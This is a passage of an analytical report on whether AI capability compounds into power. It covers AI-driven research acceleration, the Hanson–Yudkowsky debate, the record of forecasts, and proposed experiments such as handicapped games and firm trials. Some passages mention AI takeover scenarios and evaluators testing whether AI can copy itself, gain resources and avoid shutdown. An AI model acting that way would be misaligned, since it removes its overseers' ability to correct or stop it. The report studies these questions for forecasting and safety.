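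TasteVal shows that better judgment can replace some experiments, at least small ones. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict experimental results. Models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the lowest error that random variation allows, so better judgment could replace more experiments. But all the experiments fitted on one chip, and nearly all gave quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance.

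None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the problems may not have required invention. They also did not require anyone to decide what was worth studying. Anthropic tested that skill separately in *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?*, where models judged 92 pairs of proposals less well than human researchers did. A reader of the paper objects that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments while the models could not.

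### How much of the progress comes from AI labour?

Estimates vary widely for how fast the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another.

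Falling costs don't show that AI is improving itself, because cheaper chips, larger budgets and human researchers also contribute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better software alone cut the cost of reaching a given score on a science test 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. A 13-fold fall is 3.7 halvings and a 3.2-fold fall is 1.7, so software would account for a little under half of the total. This share is rough because the two estimates cover different tests and periods.

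AI systems did only part of that software research. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, by one estimate. If labour's influence on progress matches its share of cost, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or 1.6, and a 1.4-fold gain raises it by a factor of 1.1. AI would then account for between 11% and 37% of current software progress, and for about 5% to 17% of the whole fall in cost.

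That share is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. But even a large share would not prove that gains compound, because compounding requires each improvement in AI to add enough research effort to produce the next, harder improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's general capability index to estimate how much AI gains must boost research to keep software progress from slowing. They assumed that r is about one, so research effort has to double each time software efficiency doubles. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8. Even if they made research four times as productive over that period, the gain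 was only 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last if nothing else grew.

This calculation averages over a period in which AI use grew from little to considerable, so the latest gains may be larger. It also leaves out gains from choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added their measurements to the same model and found that if AI did all the research, progress could sustain itself over most of the range of plausible inputs. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, this held for only the upper half of the range, and for none of it once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

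A real acceleration could also be brief or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency. However capable AI becomes, it can at most double that efficiency. They expect work that computers can check, such as programming, to accelerate before work that depends on vision or judgment.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes an older and stronger claim, that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that leading philosophers who defend it have not supported their assumptions about growth.

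One of his targets is Nick Bostrom, who describes the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving the system further. Bostrom pointed to Moore's law and advances in software as evidence that ability could double every 18 months. If effort stayed constant, this would mean that difficulty halves each time ability doubles. If the AI then took over the work, each doubling of its ability would also double the effort, so the speed of improvement would quadruple.

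According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that only hardware grew this fast. Fifty years of exponential hardware growth produced much slower growth in intelligence, so improving intelligence became harder instead of easier. Evidence from language models supports him here, since their capability has risen by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power.

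The best reply is that progress can accelerate even if intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware. The condition on r concerns how much research a given amount of hardware can do, so a system that comes to need less compute to run can meet it without becoming more intelligent. This reply assumes that more copies can make up for less ability, an assumption Tadepalli rejects. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends a more modest hypothesis, that a period of rapid progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. That period could end well before AI became orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

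Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a 2022 draft and "undersupported" in the published version. The later wording fits the evidence better, because estimates of r fall both above and below one.

### From compounding capability to power over rivals

Even if AI capability compounds, one developer may not pull ahead, because its rivals' capabilities may compound too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

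The value of a one-year lead depends on r. Suppose again that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and that a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly one year later. When the leader completes its first doubling, its software is twice as efficient as the follower's. By its tenth doubling, it would be about six times as efficient as the follower's if r is 1.2, but only about 4% more efficient if r is 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that if acceleration becomes self-sustaining, small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power between companies or states.

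Followers can shorten the delay by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its software. They can also make up for worse software with more hardware. If the leader's software were six times as efficient, a follower with six times as many chips could run as much AI labour as the leader.

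## Why does each side discount the other's evidence?

The estimates of r in the last section come from research done by humans, so applying them to AI researchers assumes that the same pattern will hold when AIs do the research. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about when such assumptions are safe. Hanson trusted patterns that people had already measured, while Yudkowsky asked what had caused the patterns and whether those causes would last. People who disagree about returns to intelligence still tend to divide along this line, which is one reason each side sets aside results that the other finds convincing.

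### Past growth or its causes?

Hanson took what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out and ignoring the details of the present one. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining each trip, because detailed planning makes them too optimistic. For AI, Hanson looked at the four times that growth had sped up sharply, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he forecast that the world economy would one day double in size every week to month.

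*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) also discusses an early attempt at self-improvement. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed building software tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show the public a computer mouse, video conferencing and linked text. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson's explanation is that tools become powerful through thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thinks the tools did too little to improve the team itself.

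Yudkowsky's main reply to the outside view is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so the US Federal Reserve seemed able to create jobs by accepting more inflation. When it tried, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the pattern broke down because it had depended on their earlier expectations.

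Moore's law could break down in the same way, but with progress becoming faster than the law predicts. Suppose engineers double computing speed every 18 months and are then replaced by programs that run on the computers they design. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5 and so on, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe these numbers, but he argues that in any sensible model of chip design, faster designers make faster progress.

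Hanson objected that "it is easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms, accounts, theories". He wanted people to test a new theory where they have plenty of data before applying it to the distant future. His own model covered only copies of human minds, and Yudkowsky complained that it left out faster, larger and better-designed ones. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible. His answer is fair, but the forecast will be too low if all the missing factors would speed up growth.

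Each side is right about the weakness of the other's method. The outside view depends on which cases count as similar. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online commentator chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, all of which proved false. Hanson's method gave a doubling time of a month to a year in 1998 and a week to a month in 2008.

But a causal model has the same problem, because someone has to choose which cases are similar enough to supply its data. Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips imply that progress would accelerate once AI did all the research, while their figures for the US economy imply that it would slow.

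### Good reasons and excuses

The table lists six kinds of evidence that one side sets aside, with the reason it gives and what that reason implies.

| Evidence | Who discounts it | Reason | What should happen if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in games | Low-returns side | Games have fixed rules, unlike the world | A stronger player's lead shrinks as the rules get looser |
| Benchmark scores | Low-returns side | Tests are unlike real work | Scores rise much faster than usefulness |
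| Scenarios of AI takeover | Low-returns side | Long stories rarely come true | Detailed scenarios turn out badly wrong |
| Slowing science | High-returns side | Human minds and institutions are at fault | Abler or better-organised researchers slow down less |
| Powerful people who are not the cleverest | High-returns side | Human minds are all much alike | Intelligence matters far more between species than between people |
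| Small economic effects | High-returns side | Adoption takes years | Growth picks up later, even without better AI |

A reason for discounting evidence is more credible if people gave it before they saw the result and also apply it to evidence that suits them. Most of these reasons are older than the results they are now used to dismiss, so few are excuses. More often, the fault is that people apply a reason less strictly to evidence that supports their own side.

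Barak and Edelman rejected chess as a model of power in 2022, long after chess programs had beaten the best humans but before the experiments with language models in invented games. Those experiments only partly fit the claim that looser rules shrink a stronger player's lead. The best models were nearly level in card games, yet the strongest model won 45% of its games in a seven-player contest of talking and voting. The low-returns side can cite the simulated vending-machine business, where rivals narrowed the leaders' margins. But that business is also a closed world, so anyone who dismisses Hex for its fixed rules has the same reason to give these results little weight.

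In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with their opponents that AI could outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They said in advance that this would not make the underlying jobs easy to automate. Some later results fit their view. Agents that do well on coding tests wrote research papers that experts rejected, and lost money running real businesses. But AI also solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, which was real research and does not fit their view.

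This exception changed at least one forecaster's mind. In 2025 de Neufville doubted that language models could rival the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. He dropped this objection once the models could solve important open problems in mathematics. Low scores deserve as much suspicion as high ones. For example, the study of open-ended research that Kapoor and Narayanan cite graded only two papers.

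*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a sceptic who expected "doom-loop scenarios" to have little bearing on reality. The arithmetic supports this view if a catastrophe requires many independent steps, since five steps with a 50% chance each give it only about a 3% chance. But a participant on the other side argued that survival also requires many things to go right, so the answer depends on which outcome counts as the default. The steps may not be independent either, because an AI capable enough to manage one may be capable enough to manage them all.

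One detailed scenario has done fairly well so far. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. They were grading their own work, and the forecasts that have come due concern things like test scores, revenue and computing power. How much AI speeds up AI research bears more directly on compounding returns, and that was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting point.

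**Slowing science.** Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that "social factors dilute average contributions around as fast as new researchers can be added". He wrote this before Bloom and colleagues' paper, but was already responding to signs of a slowdown. Ekerdt and Wu's work partly supports a related explanation, that the average ability of researchers has fallen. Allowing for this roughly halved their measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

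The reason science has slowed also matters for what AI could do. If large research communities coordinate badly, a million copies of an AI system might too, but they would not share the problem if the cause is the years people need to learn a field. Yudkowsky cites chip research as evidence for compounding returns, because computing power grew faster than Intel's spending on research. But human engineers did that work, so if human institutions make slowing science a poor guide to AI, they also weaken the evidence from chip research.

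**Powerful people.** The argument that human minds are too alike to reveal much is also old. In 2013 Yudkowsky noted that essentially the same kind of brain had produced all known technology. He prefers to compare species, since no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. But if human minds are too alike to reveal much, the high-returns side can't cite the achievements of Olympiad medallists as evidence either.

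The comparison of species also mixes the effect of intelligence with the effect of accumulated knowledge and organisation. Hanson dates the first humans to about two million years ago, farming to about 10,000 years ago and industry to about 200 years ago. Brains changed little during the last two jumps in growth, which means that knowledge and organisation produced much of humanity's power. People on the high-returns side can reply that only a sufficiently intelligent species could accumulate knowledge and organisation. That suggests a threshold, but leaves open how much intelligence beyond the threshold is worth.

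**Economic effects.** Delay is the easiest of these reasons to abuse, because without a deadline it can explain any disappointing result. But this explanation predates the results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI also relies on slow adoption. Both sides therefore predicted small effects in 2026, and these effects favour neither.

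### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to identify the source of their disagreement and the evidence that would settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. They debated online and in video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

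Their views hardly changed. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI, not because of the debate.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. Both groups also thought AI would probably become highly capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. Only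 the last is directly about returns to intelligence, so the experiment only partly tests this report's question.

Rosenberg and colleagues used the participants' forecasts to calculate how much each possible discovery would narrow or widen the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

| What people would learn by 2030 | Expected change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Whether evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 5.4% narrower |
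| How good AI is at forecasting | 0.7% narrower |
| How AI affects economic growth in the short term | 0.1% narrower |
| Whether AI solves new mathematical problems | 1.6% wider |
| Whether leading researchers on AI alignment halve their own estimates of the risk | 10.3% wider |

AI has since solved famous mathematical problems and, Wilson found, roughly tied with a team of professional forecasters. By the participants' own estimates, neither achievement should bring the groups' views much closer.

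Even the best question, about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would narrow the gap mainly if the answer were no, which would reassure the concerned group. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of a yes. Such small expected changes follow from the rules of probability. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

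These calculations are fragile, since people may not know how they would react to new evidence. On one question, about AI killing growing numbers of people, the concerned group first said, after ten minutes' thought, that a "yes" would greatly increase their worry. After about an hour's thought, their median answer was that a "yes" would reduce it.

The two groups also trusted different people and different kinds of argument. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The concerned group cared more about whether alignment researchers changed their minds, which would give the median sceptic no information. Sceptics doubted arguments with many theoretical steps, while concerned participants doubted that past cases could be a guide to something so new. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in the same way 15 years earlier.

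Opponents sometimes persuade each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% said they had changed their beliefs, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the participants in the AI project mostly exchanged arguments, which gave them less reason to change their minds.

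### The search for a near-term disagreement

The joint statement of November 2025 grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where people from both sides also failed, to their surprise, to find strong disagreements about the near future. According to Asterisk, they agree that until AI can learn, adapt and work independently as well as the best people, its effects will spread gradually, as those of earlier technologies did. They also agree that even at the end of 2029, AI might still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight.

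When both views predict nearly the same result, seeing that result does little to settle the dispute. Suppose someone thinks the two views equally likely, and that AI has a 90% chance of saturating its benchmarks if the high-returns view is right and an 80% chance if the low-returns view is right. When the benchmarks saturate, this person's confidence in the high-returns view should rise only from 50% to 53%. If the chances had been 60% and 10%, it should have risen to 86%. Both sides can therefore watch AI improve for years and reasonably keep their views.

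Forecasts that both sides share can also be wrong. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within a year of that forecast, AI had made independent discoveries, at least in mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view will have failed or lost its use if AI as capable as the best people at virtually everything is developed and deployed within a decade. But the high-returns side would expect it to be too late to prepare by then. The signatories are working on measures that would distinguish the two futures sooner.

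### Being right about capabilities

Forecasts that can now be checked against outcomes are the closest thing to a neutral test. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over 18 months. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a Google DeepMind model reached the gold standard in 2025.

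The table gives other forecasts that Todd checked.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
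| A famous unsolved mathematical problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Output and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave most weight to superforecasters' opinions, but superforecasters turned out to be among the worst at predicting AI's capabilities. This record should make people on the low-returns side more cautious about whom they trust.

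The forecasts in the table do not show that the high-returns view is right, because most of them concern how quickly money and research turn into more capable AI, while the dispute is about how much power that capability brings. A person could have predicted every test score correctly and still expected luck, slow experiments and uncooperative people to limit what AI achieves. The one broad measure of AI's effects, on output and employment, came out as most forecasters expected, including those who had badly underestimated the technology.

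Some forecasts have also overestimated AI's effects. The high-profile predictions that AI Forecast Ledger counts as missed include that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Revenue is the closest of these measures to strategic return, because AI companies can spend it on chips and researchers. But it measures what those companies have gained, and is weak evidence of whether their customers have pulled ahead of one another. If two rival firms pay for the same model and improve equally, the AI company's revenue rises while neither firm gets ahead.

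## What experiments could move both sides?

Both views predicted much of the evidence so far, so it has changed few minds. An experiment could move both sides if they assigned clearly different probabilities to its possible results and wrote those probabilities down beforehand. Researchers have already run rough versions of some experiments that could meet this standard.

### How far should a result change someone's mind?

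The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the high-returns view is right, divided by its probability if the low-returns view is right. It tells people how far to change their beliefs:

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a test will show whether a better model's lead over a weaker one grows. Growth has an 80% chance if the high-returns view is right and a 20% chance if the low-returns view is right, so seeing it multiplies the odds on the high-returns view by 4. A believer is 90% confident in that view (odds of 9 to 1), and a sceptic is 10% confident (odds of 1 to 9). If the lead grows, the believer's confidence rises to 97% and the sceptic's to 31%. If it doesn't, the odds are divided by 4, and their confidence falls to 69% and 3%. In both cases, the person who expected the other result moves by about 21 points.

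The test is weaker if either side can explain away a result it doesn't like. The low-returns side might say that the models had seen similar games in training, and the high-returns side might say that someone set up the stronger model badly. Suppose that when such an excuse applies, the lead is equally likely to grow or not, whichever view is right. The table shows how the likelihood ratio shrinks towards one as both sides consider an excuse more likely. The last column shows how many consecutive results showing growth would take the sceptic from 10% to 90%, if excuses apply to each test independently.

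| Chance that an excuse applies | Likelihood ratio | Results needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 4 |
| 25% | 2.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 15 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 37 |

Yudkowsky sees this danger in an argument for his own side, that a superintelligence might exploit possibilities nobody has thought of. He says the argument seems impossible to defeat, which makes it "insensitive to reality", and he does not know what procedure would fix this. Those who expect low returns have an argument with the same defect, that the world is always messier than the test. Both sides should therefore list their excuses in advance, so that researchers can redesign the test until neither side has a serious excuse left.

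### Contests with unequal resources

To find out how large a disadvantage a stronger model can overcome, researchers could start two models with equal chips, armies or money, then add to the weaker model's resources until each wins half the games. The ratio of their resources at that point is an exchange rate between intelligence and resources. For example, if the stronger model wins 62% of games when its opponent has 1.5 times as many chips and 45% when its opponent has twice as many, the exchange rate is about 1.85.

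Chess players have long used handicaps in this way. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, describes playing Stockfish 14, an engine rated some 2,400 points higher. He won about 90% of games when Stockfish started without its queen and about half when it lacked both bishops, but only about 2% when it lacked a rook. He concludes that a large enough resource advantage can defeat any intelligence, so humanity might defeat a cleverer AI if it caught the AI early.

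But nobody had prepared Stockfish for games with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes how developers trained a version of another engine, Leela, for them. By late 2025, a person had to be almost an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in fast games when Leela played without its queen, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). An exchange rate measured with an unprepared player can therefore be far too low.

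At that tournament, Leela played 31 slow games without one rook against people with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, the result expected of a player rated 2321. In three-minute games with the same handicap, against some of the world's top 50 players, it performed like a player rated 2909. Leela moved quickly in both cases, so the extra time helped the humans by about 600 rating points. This supports the low-returns side, because it shows that time to think can make up for a lot of skill.

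Resources are also worth more to skilled players. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. An exchange rate between resources and skill measured with two weak models may therefore not apply to capable rivals.

Researchers could test the two views by repeating the measurement as games become longer and more complex and involve more players. The high-returns view predicts that the exchange rate will rise, and that each new generation of models will overcome a larger handicap. The low-returns view predicts that the rate will level off or fall towards one, especially when several weaker players can combine against a stronger one.

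Most of the tools for these experiments exist. *RuleSmith* (2026) presents a method that automatically adjusts a game's settings until its two sides are balanced. Its developers balanced one game using copies of a small model, then replaced one copy with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 59% of games on one side and 49% on the other. These are single evaluations, but they suggest that a small handicap would be enough to offset the much larger model's advantage in that game.

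*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) compares AI systems' ratings with their costs over 480 three-player matches of ten board games. The strongest player of Brass, a game about industry, cost about $41 a match. These results show how much playing strength costs, but handicapping the stronger players would show how large an advantage it gives them. One way to do this is to give their opponents more information. In *JEV-Star* (2026), an agent using GPT-6 won both its games of StarCraft II, a war game, against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, but lost its only game against one that could see more of the map.

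Several things could distort the results:

- Models may have trained on the game. New games from a generator like GENSTRAT's prevent this, and each model should play both before and after practising with the handicap.
- A model may lose because it refuses to bluff or attack. Researchers should use neutral wording and report refusals separately.
- One model may have better prompts or tools. Separate teams with equal budgets could set up each model.
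- The weaker player may adapt. In a 2026 challenge where Leela gave up its queen for a knight, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong lost more than he won on his first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Each pair should therefore play a long series, with early and late results reported separately.
- People may not try hard when little is at stake. That challenge offered $300, and larger prizes would help.

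This test is feasible now. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within three percentage points takes about 1,070 games. At the per-game price of Brass, the stronger player would cost about $43,000 per handicap size. Short card games would be much cheaper.

### Stronger and weaker models in real firms

A trial with real firms would measure strategic return more directly. Researchers could recruit small firms in the same line of business and randomly give half the newest model and half a model one year older, through identical software. Both groups would upgrade whenever a new model came out, so the gap would stay at a year. In some towns only one firm would get the newer model, while in others every firm would. If the newer model raises profits only where rivals lack it, the gain comes from taking business from those rivals.

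Researchers would let firms reinvest and record their profit, market share and cash every month for at least a year. The high-returns view predicts a larger lead after 12 months than after three. The low-returns view predicts that the lead will shrink as rivals copy the leader's methods and customers adjust. A lead that stayed the same size would count against both rapid catch-up and compounding.

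The trial would have to be large. If firms' yearly revenue growth has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, researchers would need about 430 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in revenue, and about 1,650 in each group for a 5% difference.

The closest experiments randomly assigned models to individual workers. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 translators one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model raised earnings per minute by 16.1%, and gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

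*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a second experiment, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. A tenfold increase in computing power cut it by about 6%, an elasticity of only 0.03, though this estimate was not statistically significant.

In the same experiment, graders scored the work out of 7. On analytical tasks, AI working alone gained about half a point for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models scored above 6. But people using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. The low-returns side can cite this as a human bottleneck, while the high-returns side can reply that a firm could let the AI work alone. The tasks took about 26 minutes and the models had few tools, so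 a longer trial should include firms whose agents act without approval, within a spending limit.

Experiments with firms have randomised access to AI or information about using it, rather than the capability of the model. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* gave some Kenyan business owners a GPT-4-based assistant and found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. *Mapping AI into Production* gave some of 515 startups information about how other firms had reorganised around AI. Those startups earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest, and the gains were largest among the most successful. Knowing how to use AI may therefore matter more than having the latest model, so a trial comparing models would need to give both groups the same training.

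Negotiators would be easier to study than firms. In the bargaining games of *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), stronger models consistently won larger payoffs from weaker ones. Project Deal found a similar advantage with real goods, but a person's results in one market did not affect the next. A longer version could hold a market every week for six months, let people keep their profits, and allow them to change their instructions or stop dealing with agents they distrusted.

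Firms could spoil the comparison by buying a better model, so researchers should track which models each firm uses and analyse it in the group it started in. They should count bankrupt firms as having zero revenue, because leaving them out would make a risky model look better than it is. They should also record refusals, since a model may decline to use a profitable but dishonest tactic. The negotiation trial is feasible now, while the trial with firms mainly needs money and a year or more.

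### How much does better AI help each field of research?

Jones's model of research and its bottlenecks could provide a third test, if researchers estimated its inputs separately for each field. For each task in a project, Jones suggests comparing AI with people:

AI's cost advantage = AI's output per dollar / a person's output per dollar

AI should take over a task once this number exceeds one. Jones's example is PaperBench, a test that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system in 2025 could do 21% of the replication work.

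Researchers could estimate θ, the strength of the bottlenecks, by improving one task and leaving the others unchanged. The table shows how much a project with two equally important tasks should then improve.

| θ | One task 10 times better | One task 100 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bottleneck) | 5.5 times | 50.5 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| −1 (Jones's typical field) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

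Both sides expect better AI to speed up mathematics and software, so results there would do little to show which side is right. A more informative study would use a field that depends on experiments, such as enzyme design, and give each successive AI model the same budget and number of laboratory tests. The high-returns side predicts that progress per test will keep rising as models find ways around the experimental bottleneck, while the low-returns side predicts that it will level off.

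A fixed task list could hide such a shortcut, so judges should score only the final enzyme and let teams skip or replace tasks. An independent laboratory should measure the enzymes, using a target with no published results. Each model should get the same laboratory tools and equally good prompts, and the grading should separate refusals from failures, since models may decline some biological work. Rival teams should not see one another's results until the end. Small prizes may attract only easy problems, so companies could supply ones they need to solve. Comparisons in machine learning and enzyme design are feasible now, but one based on approved drugs would take many years.

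### Returns curves registered in advance

Each side could also predict the shape of the returns curve before the next generation of models appears. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that each side express its view as explicit growth curves relating investment to returns, and state which curves past observations rule out. Each side would then forecast from all the remaining curves, not just the best-fitting one, so that its forecast would show its uncertainty.

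The exchange rate from unequal contests would be good to forecast because, unlike a success rate, it has no ceiling. Suppose each of the last two generations could beat its predecessor even when the predecessor had up to twice its resources. As a hypothetical example, the two sides might register these forecasts for the next generation.

| Exchange rate for the next generation | High-returns forecast | Low-returns forecast | Likelihood ratio |
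|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 30% | 35% | 0.9 |
| Above 2.5 | 60% | 15% | 4 |

A result below 1.5 or above 2.5 should change minds, but one in between would hardly matter. If the two columns of forecasts had been nearly identical, the organisers would have known the test was useless before spending any money on it. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk made a similar calculation for single events, but not for curves like these.

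The sides would also have to agree on what counts as a generation. A company could release a small improvement under a new name, or a model that plays better only because it uses more compute per game. The forecasts should define a generation by a specific increase in training compute or in a general capability index, and fix the spending per game, the prompts and the tools. Developers might train on a public test, so the organisers should keep the games secret and publish only a digital fingerprint that can later prove the games were not changed. The forecasts should also specify how to count refusals, what prizes human players will get, and how long opponents will have to adapt.

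Yudkowsky warned that economists still argue about whether their formal models' predictions have come true, so the two sides should choose a judge and a data source in advance. He expected even a good model to answer only a few yes-or-no questions. This test is the easiest to start because people can register forecasts now and use the unequal contests to settle them as soon as the next generation is available.
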